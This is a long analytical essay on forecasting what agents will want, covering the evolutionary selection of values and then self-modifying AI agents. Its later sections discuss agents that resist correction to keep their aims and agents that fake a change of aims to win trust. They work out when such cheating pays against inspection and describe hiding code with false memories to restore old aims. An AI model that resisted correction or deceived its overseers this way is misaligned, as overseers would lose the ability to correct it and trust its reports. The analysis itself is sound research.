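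A creature that can model consequences can reason from biology or consult records of other lives, instead of learning only from how many offspring it has itself. Suppose creatures leave one offspring on average, with a standard deviation of about one. Detecting a difference of 0.001 offspring between two ways of life would then take records of about 8 million lives of each kind. A large civilisation could collect that many, though no individual could do so from experience.

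Tastes would still be useful to a creature with good models, just as a chess player who knows that she wants to win still finds it useful to treat a queen as worth nine pawns. In Samuelson and Swinkels's theory, a taste corrects for errors in the creature's estimates, so it loses its value only where those estimates become reliable. We might therefore expect an explicit aim to take over first in decisions with well-understood results, while something like hunger continues to govern the rest.

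Tastes may also work well enough that selection has nothing left to improve. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow made a related point about aliens in Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won’t Go Away* (2014). Hanson had argued that beings a million years more advanced than us would be adapted to their latest environment, not their first. Barkow replied that evolution can be extremely slow when something already works very well. Hanson's second message of 1997 also allows that if more direct values have the same effect as wanting descendants, evolution may never go on to produce that more abstract aim.

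People today are a partial test, because they already know how to have more children than they do. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men have that wish. He concludes that human preferences are out of equilibrium with modern conditions, and that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve to fit them. They might come to want reproductive success directly, develop an instinctive aversion to birth control, or adopt a culture that favours large families.

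Only a direct desire for reproductive success would fit Hanson's forecast, but so far culture seems to have done more than such a desire to raise birth rates. Among the Hutterites, a religious community whose growth Bostrom cites, women had nine children on average. Hutterites oppose birth control and see a large family as a sign of God's blessing. In their circumstances, this belief leads to about as many children as wanting descendants for their own sake would.

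Explicitly wanting descendants would be an advantage when a new way of reproducing appeared. Someone who regards large families as a blessing might refuse to run copies of herself on a computer, whereas someone who wants descendants of any kind would start at once. So the fourth premise is most plausible for a world in which the means of reproduction keep changing. If they stop changing, tastes will have time to adapt to them.

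### Other aims that lead to the same behaviour

Suppose one lineage wants as many descendants as possible and another wants to fill the universe with music. If the music lovers are patient and reason well, they will see that they can make far more music later by first acquiring territory, resources and descendants. Until they start using resources to make music, they behave exactly like their rivals, and selection favours neither lineage. Selection does disfavour a third lineage that wants music now.

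I think this objection is the most serious, because it can be true even if selection continues and thinking improves. It also explains why the past is a poor guide. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so a desire to multiply had to be built into their everyday drives. Parents also pass on their values unreliably, so a patient person who has children to advance a cause may find that the children don't care about it.

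One reply is that the music lovers must eventually divert some resources from growth to music. If they give up a tenth of their growth for concerts from the start, they become the slower lineage in the example and fall behind by a factor of 20,000. If they wait until all competition has ended, they lose no ground, but competition may never end, in which case they will never make any music.

Copying errors also matter here, because descendants who lose their patience will fall behind even if they still love music, while those who lose the love of music but keep expanding will not. Selection therefore preserves patience but not the distant aim, which can drift. That aim might become a bare desire for descendants, but it could equally become a wish for more cathedrals.

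The objection refutes the claim that selection must favour valuing descendants as such. It does not refute Hanson's more modest forecast, in *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), that competition will eventually favour whichever units plan best for the distant future. Predators plan for part of a chase, farmers for a year, and modern organisations for a few years. Longer plans usually fail, partly because nobody has to answer for them. Hanson notes that a bad five-year plan can ruin a career, but someone who makes a bad fifty-year plan may retire in comfort before anyone finds out.

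Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, accepts that this could happen but points out that a handful of examples is a weak basis for extrapolation. He cites evidence that more patient populations tend to be richer and more productive, which suggests that taking a long view can be an advantage in some environments. But being richer today doesn't mean a population will dominate the world in ten thousand years. Animals got too little feedback to learn what leaves descendants, and anyone planning for the distant future gets even less.

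Hanson added to the 2021 essay a concession that there may be many equilibria, and that in one of them maximising reproduction might also maximise some other set of values. An example would be a world where audiences choose their partners by musical skill. He doubts that anyone could maintain the necessary conditions for long, and he thinks the equilibrium might drift towards supporting different values.

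### Exact copying

Selection needs variation, which advanced creatures may be able to prevent. Bostrom describes how they could compare every copy of an upload with the original before running it, or encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine.

Bostrom gives two reasons why this wouldn't be enough. First, new variants also arise through learning and growth, contact with new ideas, and combining parts of different minds in untried ways. To rule these out, a society might have to ban experiment and enhancement altogether. Second, the original population may already contain some individuals who care most about multiplying. He thinks some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up all leisure if this increased their numbers.

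Exact copying would help these people, because it would stop the loss of one member in a thousand that could otherwise cancel a small advantage. So perfect copying freezes preferences only if everyone starts with the same ones, or if something else prevents the faster-growing types from taking over. Otherwise it makes selection among the existing types more efficient, although it can't produce an aim that none of them has.

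Bostrom also describes a possible future in which it would be harder to say where a preference is stored. Uploads might save money by hiring specialised mental modules instead of keeping their own, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions. The decision module would read the upload's goals and manage its affairs accordingly. At first the goals would still belong to the upload, but competition might favour bundles of modules that worked well together, and eventually there might be no individual mind whose preferences we could ask about. He claims only that we have no strong reason to be confident this won't happen.

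### Stopping the competition

The remaining way to escape selection is to stop it, which Bostrom argues only a singleton could do. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a widely shared moral code that enforced itself. A smaller power could protect a way of life it valued inside its own borders, for instance by taxing those who only worked and subsidising those who also danced and played. But this would somewhat reduce its productivity, and less scrupulous powers would outgrow it.

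Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers a broader possibility he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers but tended to win fights over land because farming supported more people on it. He thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that each community can ignore its competitors.

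Assadi uses this list to set a minimum probability, assuming that competition would prevail if all three were absent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no lasting world government will form, a 60 per cent chance that coordination will fail if none does, and a 70 per cent chance that defence won't have a strong advantage if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't recommend any. He argues that someone who dismisses an evolutionary future has to be very confident that at least one of the three will appear.

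Each of them might also fail to last. States have grown larger over history, but none has ever ruled the world, and Assadi notes that a world government lasting a million years would still cover only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left. Strong defences would protect a community from dying out but not from becoming an ever smaller share of the whole, two outcomes that Bostrom distinguishes. Hanson agrees that a strong civilisation-wide government could almost stop evolution, but only until it met aliens who were still evolving, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly decay.

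Rich countries keep many practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, but Assadi gives two reasons to think this freedom is temporary. First, income per person can't grow forever on fixed resources, and if population catches up, people will again have little to spare. Second, technology has been changing too fast for selection to establish the practices that suit any one stage, and selection will have more time to work if progress slows. However, he also suggests that artificial minds that never die, and whose goals are deliberately kept from changing, might hold a civilisation's values steady.

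### When others can see what you want

Bostrom's subsidy for those who dance and play has a weakness if the government can see only behaviour, because creatures that care only about having descendants will take up dancing to qualify. They will have learned to please the government, as Hanson predicts. If the government can inspect minds and subsidises a real love of dancing, pretending won't help, and loving to dance will become an advantage.

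Economists have studied this difference with games in which payoffs stand for reproductive success. Suppose one creature proposes how to divide 10 units of food, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about food will accept 1 unit. A proud responder refuses anything below 4. If proposers can tell the two types apart, they offer the proud type 4 and the other type 1, so pride spreads. If they can't, and proud responders are rare, they offer everyone 1, and the proud responders get nothing because they refuse it.

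Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published general results of this kind in 2007. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning the players couldn't all do better by jointly acting differently. When preferences are hidden and players meet at random, players in a stable outcome behave as if each wanted only its own payoff.

Creatures rarely meet at random, however. They tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, show that this changes the result even when preferences are hidden. They measure sorting by an index that runs from 0, when creatures meet at random, to 1, when each type meets only its own kind. For a rare type, the index is simply the chance of meeting another of the same type. They find that selection favours a creature that maximises

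(1 − k) × (its payoff, given what the other does) + k × (its payoff if the other did the same as it does),

where k, the weight on morality, equals the index. At k = 0 the creature is selfish. At k = 1 it always does what would be best if everyone did it, as Immanuel Kant recommended.

For example, suppose two creatures look after a shared shelter. If one puts in effort x and the other effort y, the first gets x + y − x². A selfish creature puts in 0.5 whatever the other does, and a fully moral one puts in 1. If the index is 0.5, as it is between siblings who each inherit a preference from one parent at random, the formula gives an effort of 0.75. If everyone puts in 0.75, each gets about 0.94. A rare selfish creature meets its own kind half the time and gets 0.75, and meets creatures that put in 0.75 the other half and gets 1, for an average of 0.875. A rare fully moral creature also averages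 0.875, so neither can spread.

If minds that can copy themselves worked mostly with their own copies, their index would be close to 1, and they would treat each other almost as Kant advised. This result need not contradict Hanson. Alger and Weibull note that their formula matches what the biologist William Hamilton called inclusive fitness, which counts the success of relatives who carry the same genes. A creature that cared about the spread of its own type, and reasoned correctly, would put the same effort into the shelter. But its preference might take the form of a moral rule that doesn't refer to descendants.

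Hanson later revised his forecast about self-knowledge. In *More On Evolved Values*, he still expects some inner part of an evolved mind to know that it wants long-term influence, but he no longer expects the conscious part to admit it. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and to show which allies the creature supports. Different creatures would then proclaim different sacred values, much as people do now. In this report's terms, the explicit aim would drive their choices, but their self-reports would be neither faithful nor grounded.

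He adds that the gap must shrink if others can monitor a creature's decisions closely, because they would notice the hypocrisy. If they can also inspect its mind, a press secretary is no use. A creature that ultimately wants only to have more descendants may then struggle to attract partners, and selection may favour one that really values what its partners value. Bostrom thinks mature technology might allow such inspection, and that creatures might use it to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. Advanced technology would therefore help a creature pursue an explicit aim, but could also put it at a disadvantage for having that aim.

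### Values that spread without births

People also get values from people other than their parents, so a value can spread faster than its holders reproduce. Vallinder cites an estimate that the number of Christians grew from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or about 40 per cent a decade. Higher birth rates and better care during plagues contributed, but Christianity probably also needed many converts to grow that fast. Some modern populations have done so through births alone, but ancient death rates were much higher.

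Hanson warns that a habit that spreads won't necessarily last. If you make the colour purple more popular but leave fewer descendants as a result, the traits that led you to promote purple will decline, and eventually purple will too. This holds if purple depends on people like you, but not if other people keep adopting it. Suppose a value causes its holders to have 20 per cent fewer children than other people, but they always pass it on, and in each generation a tenth of other people's children adopt it. The share of the population that holds the value then settles at half.

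Hanson could reply that selection will favour families that resist conversion, and some evidence supports this. Vallinder mentions a study arguing that groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews have high birth rates and succeed in keeping their children in the group. But a later assessment found that the growth of some of these groups may be slowing. New ways of persuading people can also spread much faster than inherited resistance to them. I don't see how anyone could be confident about whether persuasion or resistance would prevail over a million years.

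Values can also change by chance. Biologists call it drift when a trait becomes more or less common through luck in who passes it on. Drift matters more when there are fewer competitors. In a standard model from genetics, a practice that gives one of 10 cultures a 1 per cent advantage eventually takes over about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it gave no advantage. Among 10,000 cultures, the same practice takes over only about 2 per cent of the time, but that is 200 times as often as one with no advantage.

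Hanson now worries that humanity is in the position of the 10 cultures. In a 2024 talk, summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he argued that competition between cultures matters more for adaptation than competition within them, that the number of separate cultures has fallen greatly in the last few centuries, and that there is less war and famine to eliminate the cultures that fail. Cultures keep changing, but little now pushes the changes in a useful direction. By October 2026, he was warning in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find a way to drive adaptation without mass death and fragmentation.

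This worry is in tension with the first premise of his forecast. If selection among cultures is weak, our values for the next few centuries may have little to do with leaving descendants. The two ideas are compatible if drifting cultures eventually collapse and more fertile ones replace them, but then the forecast is about a world after several such collapses.

People disagree about how much values have already changed. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a series of debates on this between Hanson and others. Hanson holds that attitudes to gender, family, work and religion have changed so much that we should expect almost unlimited change, with or without artificial intelligence. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people have mainly changed how they pursue their values, while a core of values such as happiness has stayed much the same. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks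 most people from the past would approve of our world once they understood it, and says he would mostly accept a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC.

They could settle part of this by testing whether a preference survives a change of belief, as with Anna's move to the capital. A worshipper of Apollo who prayed only for good harvests would presumably stop if he learned about fertiliser, but one who loved Apollo would not. Hanson replies to Grace that people don't know which of their aims are means and which are ends, so they can't say which ones they want the future to keep. If he is right, that is also a reason not to assume that our descendants will easily know their aims.

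### How to judge such a forecast

Anyone who says what creatures will want after a long period of competition should be able to answer these questions:

- *What is multiplying?* It might be genes, whole minds, firms or ideas, and each favours different preferences. The forecast should also say whether success means numbers or control of resources, since a few large agents could own most of a world full of small ones.
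- *How large is the advantage, and how long must it last?* An advantage of 0.1 per cent needs about 14,000 periods to bring a one-in-a-million lineage level. The forecaster should say how long a period is and why the advantage wouldn't reverse.
- *How many members switch sides?* Conversion, copying errors and disobedient children can cancel a small advantage completely.
- *How many independent competitors are there?* With only a few, luck may matter more than any advantage.
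- *What might stop the competition?* A forecast that relies on competition should give a probability that no world government, treaty or strong defence will end it, and say for how long.
- *Which other aims would produce the same behaviour?* If a patient music lover would act in the same way, the forecast is about patience, and the forecaster needs a further argument to show what the creature ultimately wants.
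- *Who can see the preference, and who meets whom?* Visible preferences and frequent dealings with one's own kind can both favour creatures that don't simply pursue their own success.
- *Does the evidence cover form, encoding and self-knowledge separately?* By this standard, Hanson's case is fairly good for patient, expansive behaviour if competition lasts, weaker for an explicit aim of having descendants, and weakest for creatures that would tell us about it.

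## Forecasting preferences when agents can inspect and rewrite themselves

Competition changes what a population wants by replacing some creatures with others. An agent that can edit its own code could change what it wants within hours, without being replaced. To forecast what it will want, we have to predict which edits it would choose to make.

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to keep its present preferences because it judges any change by them. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and expects the future to contain 100 tonnes of them if it keeps this aim. If it rewrites itself to want thumbtacks, it will lose interest in paperclips, and the future will contain only 10 tonnes of them. The rewritten agent would be satisfied with that, but the agent making the decision still wants paperclips, so it decides against the rewrite.

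Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. The agent would then work against everything it had cared about for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects capable agents to guard their aims closely. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that the argument covers only final aims, since an agent will drop a means that has stopped working. He thinks keeping an aim may matter more to a software agent than survival does, because a program that can copy itself need not care which copy survives as long as something continues to pursue the aim.

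### What the argument assumes

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when the argument holds. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

Suppose the program gets 1 for each win and 0 for each loss, and values each game at nine-tenths of the one before. An endless run of wins is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The program wins half its games, so its future is worth 5. After using the bug it would have no reason to play well and would win perhaps one game in twenty, which is worth 0.5. What it does depends on how it evaluates the change:

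| How the agent judges the future | Value of staying as it is | Value of using the bug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| By its present function, assuming its play won't change | 5 | 5 | Indifferent, so may ruin itself by accident |
| By its present function, foreseeing that its play will get worse | 5 | 0.5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of the last kind, if it starts with the best policy, never makes an edit that leaves it acting worse by its original aims. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, which real agents would have to learn. The result is also a problem for designers, because an agent given the wrong aims will resist correction, and one built to learn its aims gradually may edit itself to stop learning.

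The aim must also concern the future. A nurse who cares only about not falsifying a record today has no reason to protect her scruples for next year. An agent whose ranking shifts with time may edit itself to preserve what it wants now. For example, if the hyperbolic discounter described earlier foresees switching to the smaller reward, it has a reason to remove the reversal, which may change how it treats every later delay.

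Preference gaps, where an agent can't rank two options, weaken the argument. The agent has no reason to refuse an edit that makes it choose one option over the other. A series of such edits could leave it worse off, just as a series of swaps could, unless it compares each edit with everything it has already given up. Even so, two identical agents could fill the same gap in opposite ways, and a forecaster couldn't predict which way either would go.

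If an agent has conflicting preferences, the outcome may depend on which one is in control when the agent can edit itself. Suppose a woman plans in the evening to go running the next morning, but wants to stay in bed when she wakes. She could delete the appeal of a warm bed in the evening, or delete her guilt in the morning. She has more reason to edit herself in the evening, when she is planning ahead and cares how she will feel next year, than in the morning, when she wants another half hour in bed and hardly cares about next year. We might therefore expect long-sighted preferences to win such conflicts, provided that the edits last.

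People often let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those values are. People also sometimes change their values on purpose. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom points out that she may already want to become a person who cares in that way. If so, the change satisfies one of her present preferences.

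### Giving up half an aim to gain trust

Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that uses a lot of memory and will almost never affect a choice, or change its aims because others care what those aims are. Trust is the most important exception for forecasting.

Suppose the paperclip maker would produce 100 tonnes alone, but could form an alliance with a thumbtack maker. Together they would have enough material for 300 tonnes of goods, and would use half for paperclips and half for thumbtacks. The paperclip maker would get 150 tonnes, so by its present aim it should accept. But each expects the other to cheat once the other is strong enough. If both adopt a shared aim and can show that they have, neither will want to cheat.

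Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that the paperclip maker would not get the same result by only behaving as if it had the shared aim, because its partner responds to the aim itself, to the extent that the partner can see it. Most such changes are therefore worthwhile only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its aims. An agent far stronger than everyone else would have little reason to change its aims.

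The paperclip maker would do still better by faking the change and later using all 300 tonnes for paperclips. Suppose that if its partner caught it, the alliance would collapse and it would be back to 100 tonnes. If the probability of being caught is q, faking yields 300 − 200q tonnes on average, which is less than the 150 it would get by really changing only if q is above 0.75. A moderately good inspection would therefore not be enough to make it honest. If being caught meant losing everything, a probability just above 0.5 would be enough to deter it.

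The wording of the shared aim also matters. Miller and colleagues describe agents that give half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. An agent that took this literally and maximised the weighted total would make only thumbtacks if they took slightly fewer resources to make. The allies would do better to maximise the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of thumbtacks, because that score is highest when resources are split evenly between the two.

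Miller and colleagues describe another way for the deal to go wrong. A powerful third agent arrives that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless the allies adopt its aims. They agree, because by their shared aim the extra thumbtacks that peace would produce are worth having no paperclips. The former paperclip maker ends up opposed to paperclips after two voluntary changes, each an improvement by the aim it had at the time.

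It could have protected itself by adding a condition ruling out any later change that was worse by its original aim. But the thumbtack maker would then have less reason to trust it, because it could still reject changes based on its old aim. Multiplying the two quantities would also have helped, since a world with no paperclips would score zero.

### Whether agents would write their preferences down

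A partner can check an agent's aims much more easily if they are written in one place. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro predicts, for a different reason, that self-improving systems will represent their aims as utility functions. He argues that even if designers bury an agent's first aims in a complicated algorithm, the agent will realise that its future versions will also edit themselves, and that it should make its present aims clear if those edits are to serve them.

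An agent that copies its whole program exactly also copies any preferences buried in it, so reliable copying is a weaker reason to write preferences down than it first appears. Writing an aim down helps when the successor has a different design, because the agent can transfer the aim without the machinery around it. It also helps the agent check whether a rewrite would serve that aim. Everitt and colleagues discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will serve its aims. The program can't prove this for aims it has no way to state.

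The main drawback of writing a value down is that detail is lost. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value runs through the whole mind, rather than being one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. Its example is an old friendship. Meeting the friend again may produce a moment of warmth, but that feeling alone doesn't bring back the old habits of being together. Someone who wrote down "I value my friend" would record very little of what the friendship involved. The essay allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking.

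Suppose an agent with many separate tastes finds a short rule that agrees with them in 95 out of 100 kinds of choice. The rule would make it choose wrongly, by its present preferences, in the other five. Goal preservation therefore gives the agent a reason not to adopt the rule, unless the rule brings some larger benefit. The agent could add five exceptions, but each one makes the rule harder to state and check.

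*Value systematization* describes a trade-off between simplifying values and keeping existing ones. The clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare and requires its followers to accept conclusions that most people reject. Few people feel a need to simplify their taste in food this way. The essay predicts that early advanced AI systems will simplify their values less than people do, because they will have more room to store complicated ones.

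Omohundro thinks that, if it doesn't take too many resources, an agent examining itself will also want to remove inconsistencies in its preferences before anyone can exploit them by using the agent as a money pump. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit it, or that refuses all bets, may lose little by staying inconsistent and save itself some effort. They disagree mostly about how dangerous the agent's surroundings are, so a forecaster needs to know which other agents it is likely to meet.

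Readable preferences can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. An agent known to refuse low offers, like the proud responders described earlier, tends to get better ones, so an agent that would visibly accept anything does badly. Miller and colleagues point out that holding out for more can also fail, since two agents that each insist on 80 of 100 dollars would get nothing.

An agent that others know to be honest may even be unable to hide information by staying silent. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence shows that the castle is weak.

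If losing the castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 20, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent whose word no one trusts always loses 20. If the castle were worth only 30, honesty would be better, with an average loss of 15.

Hiding its aims can also hurt an agent, because once agents can make their aims readable, others will wonder why it hasn't. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents might submit their code to a shared program that publishes only their aims. This would protect their other secrets but not their bargaining position. Explicit preferences are therefore most likely in agents that often change their design and depend on partners, and least likely in agents that work alone and can copy themselves whole.

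### When the world turns out to be different

An agent may later learn that something its written aim refers to doesn't exist. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one that contains only the particles of modern physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects as input and the new model doesn't provide one.

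de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to translate the old aim. For each state in the new picture, the agent works out the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one, then averages the old values using those probabilities.

Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse and classes every plant as either alive, worth 1, or dead, worth 0. It then learns to distinguish growing, dormant and dead plants. If these match "alive" with probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a growing plant is worth 1, a dead plant is worth 0, and a dormant plant is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent would therefore give up one growing plant to save three dormant ones, which are worth 1.5 in total.

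A botanist would object that dormant plants are alive, so their value should be 1, not 0.5. If the agent wanted live plants for their flowers this week, the value should be 0. The right translation depends on why the agent valued live plants, and a utility function over the old states doesn't record that. Even if everyone agreed on 0.5, that could mean either that a dormant plant is half as good as a growing one or that the agent doesn't know which of two very different values is correct. In the second case, the agent should look for more evidence.

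De Blanc's method finds the probabilities by searching for translations in both directions between the two pictures, so that each reproduces the other's predictions about sensor readings and the effects of actions as closely as possible. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation gave the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other position 0, as most people would expect.

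The middle position was harder to place because it matched the old second and third positions with a probability of about a half each. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would have given a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle. Whether those values are right depends on whether the agent wanted to be one step from the wall or about a third of the way along.

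The search also produced several translations depending on where it started, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A more basic problem is that the method matches states by what they predict, but two states can predict nearly the same things and still differ in the one respect the agent cares about.

Goal preservation can't determine which translation an agent should choose. It requires the agent to judge a change by its present aims, which don't apply to the new states until the agent has a translation. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which keep the same form whatever it learns. De Blanc rejects this for artificial agents because their builders care about changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may tamper with them.

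People mostly don't translate their preferences into the terms of physics. According to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, we keep our everyday picture of persons and objects and consult physics only when we need it. One reader replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Advanced agents may do the same. *Value systematization* predicts that even superintelligent agents will have concepts at many scales, so they could keep the concept "apple" alongside "atom".

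That works only while the old concept still refers to something. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes discussions of the subject for usually relying on examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. A harder case is someone who believes that everyone's views should count equally, in a world where people can copy themselves. If one person makes a million copies, she and her copies might get one vote between them or a million and one. Her neighbours could all have sincerely supported equality and still disagree about which answer is faithful to it.

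### How completely an agent could know itself

An agent that can read its own code may still be unsure of its preferences. A language model that read its own weights, for example, would need experiments to find out what it prefers, just as its developers do. It could run more experiments than they can, and faster, but it would still have to interpret the results.

An agent that inspects itself might also have reason to distrust what it finds. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that changed its aims to win trust and now sincerely holds the new ones. Before the change, it would have benefited from hiding a program that would later restore the old aims, and from planting false memories to conceal it. The agent can search for such a program, but neither it nor its partners can be sure that the search, or the agent's memory of it, is reliable.

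Even an agent that understood its code perfectly could not always forecast its choices. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, and it always reads the forecast first and then presses the button that was not predicted, so the forecast is always wrong. Forecasting a probability instead does not always help. If the agent presses green whenever the forecast gives red at least a 50 per cent chance, and presses red otherwise, then the true chance of red is 0 after any forecast of 50 per cent or more and 100 per cent after any lower one, so no forecast is accurate.

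This rules out something quite specific, which is a method that gives every possible agent a correct forecast of its choice before it chooses, when the agent can respond to the forecast. It leaves a good deal open:

- Someone else may predict the choice correctly and keep the prediction secret.
- An agent that ignores forecasts, or likes to fulfil them, can know its choice in advance.
- The contrary agent can know its own preference, which is to prove forecasts wrong.

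An agent can know its preferences without being able to predict its choices. A chess program may have the goal of winning written into its code, but it still has to analyze the position to find its next move. An agent that tried to predict its choice by simulating itself in full would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and so on without end. It can instead use a simplified model of itself, as people do, and accept some errors.

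The policies an agent can adopt are also limited, because it has to specify a new policy somehow, for instance as program text. Call each such text a name, and suppose there are only three. If a policy can respond to each name with either of two actions, there are eight possible policies, which is too many for three names. Adding a name widens the gap, because it doubles the number of policies. Everitt and colleagues use the same reasoning for infinite sets to show that some policies must lack names. This prevents an agent from choosing among all conceivable policies but doesn't prevent it from understanding the one it has.

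### Whether reflection would make agents agree

Suppose many different agents had all the relevant facts, made no errors of logic and thought for as long as they liked. If they all came to want the same things, we could forecast their preferences without knowing what they wanted at first.

The series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) sets out the case for expecting people's moral views to converge. Much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes and from reasoning errors that people would admit if shown them. Advanced AI could correct both, and could let each person run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection, from different starting points.

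MacAskill doubts that this would be enough. People who begin with different values and different ideas of what counts as good reflection may reach very different conclusions without making any mistake. Many also wouldn't want to act on what they would conclude. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Someone who suspects that, after endless reflection, she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger will probably still buy her partner a birthday present.

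Great wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. MacAskill checks this against the behaviour of billionaires. They own about 16 trillion dollars, which would bring in 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. He treats this as weak evidence. Even if people became more altruistic, they could still disagree about what is good.

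More generally, he argues that if there are moral facts, most people may well find them strange, and so may not care about them even after learning them. If believing a moral claim always motivates people somewhat to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If there are no moral facts, he sees little reason to expect agents with different starting points to reach exactly the same view.

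A believer in convergence could reply that a truth seems strange only before we understand it, as most people once found it strange that the Earth moves. But people accepted that because the evidence left them little choice and they did not have to do anything differently. A moral truth that required them to give up their partners' presents would need to change what they want as well as what they believe.

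Bostrom makes the same point about agents in general. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final aim, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way but is indifferent to any that will happen on a future Tuesday. The man could plan brilliantly, though Bostrom allows that he may be irrational in some deeper sense. Bostrom also allows that a fully rational agent might be moved by moral facts, but says an agent could be extremely intelligent without being rational in that sense.

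*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) is more favorable to convergence. It suggests that some ways of thinking beat others almost everywhere, and that nearly all minds may develop a drive to keep as many options open as possible. Bostrom would agree that most agents have reason to seek resources and knowledge, but only as means to their other goals. Like the patient music lovers described earlier and their rivals, such agents behave alike only until they start using what they have collected. To argue for convergence, one has to show that agents would come to value the means instead of their original ends, as when someone who saves for her retirement comes to love money. An agent that foresees this change has a reason to prevent it, in order to preserve its goals.

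It also gives the paperclip maker a reason to avoid open-ended moral reflection if that might end its interest in paperclips. An agent that already wants to have whatever aims it would endorse on reflection has a reason to reflect, since doing so serves one of its present preferences. An agent with preference gaps, or with aims it has to translate, also has a reason to reflect, because its present preferences leave some questions open.

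Agents that can inspect and rewrite themselves may still end up with different preferences. *Value systematization* suggests that an AI system that values obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, while one that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value getting high reward. Researchers could give copies of one agent the same arguments in different orders and measure how much their final preferences differ. If the copies end up wanting different things, agents that started with different values are unlikely to converge.

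Competition might also make agents alike, even if they never reflect on their preferences. Miller and colleagues consider a world in which many agents compete for scarce resources, share the same technology, die if they fall slightly behind and can't agree to limit the competition. If agents gain allies by caring more about being a good ally, each has to care about it more than its neighbours do, until almost nothing is left of what it originally wanted. They stress that competition may not lead to a single set of aims. An aggressive agent does well among passive ones, but aggressive agents waste resources fighting each other, so a mixture of the two could last indefinitely.
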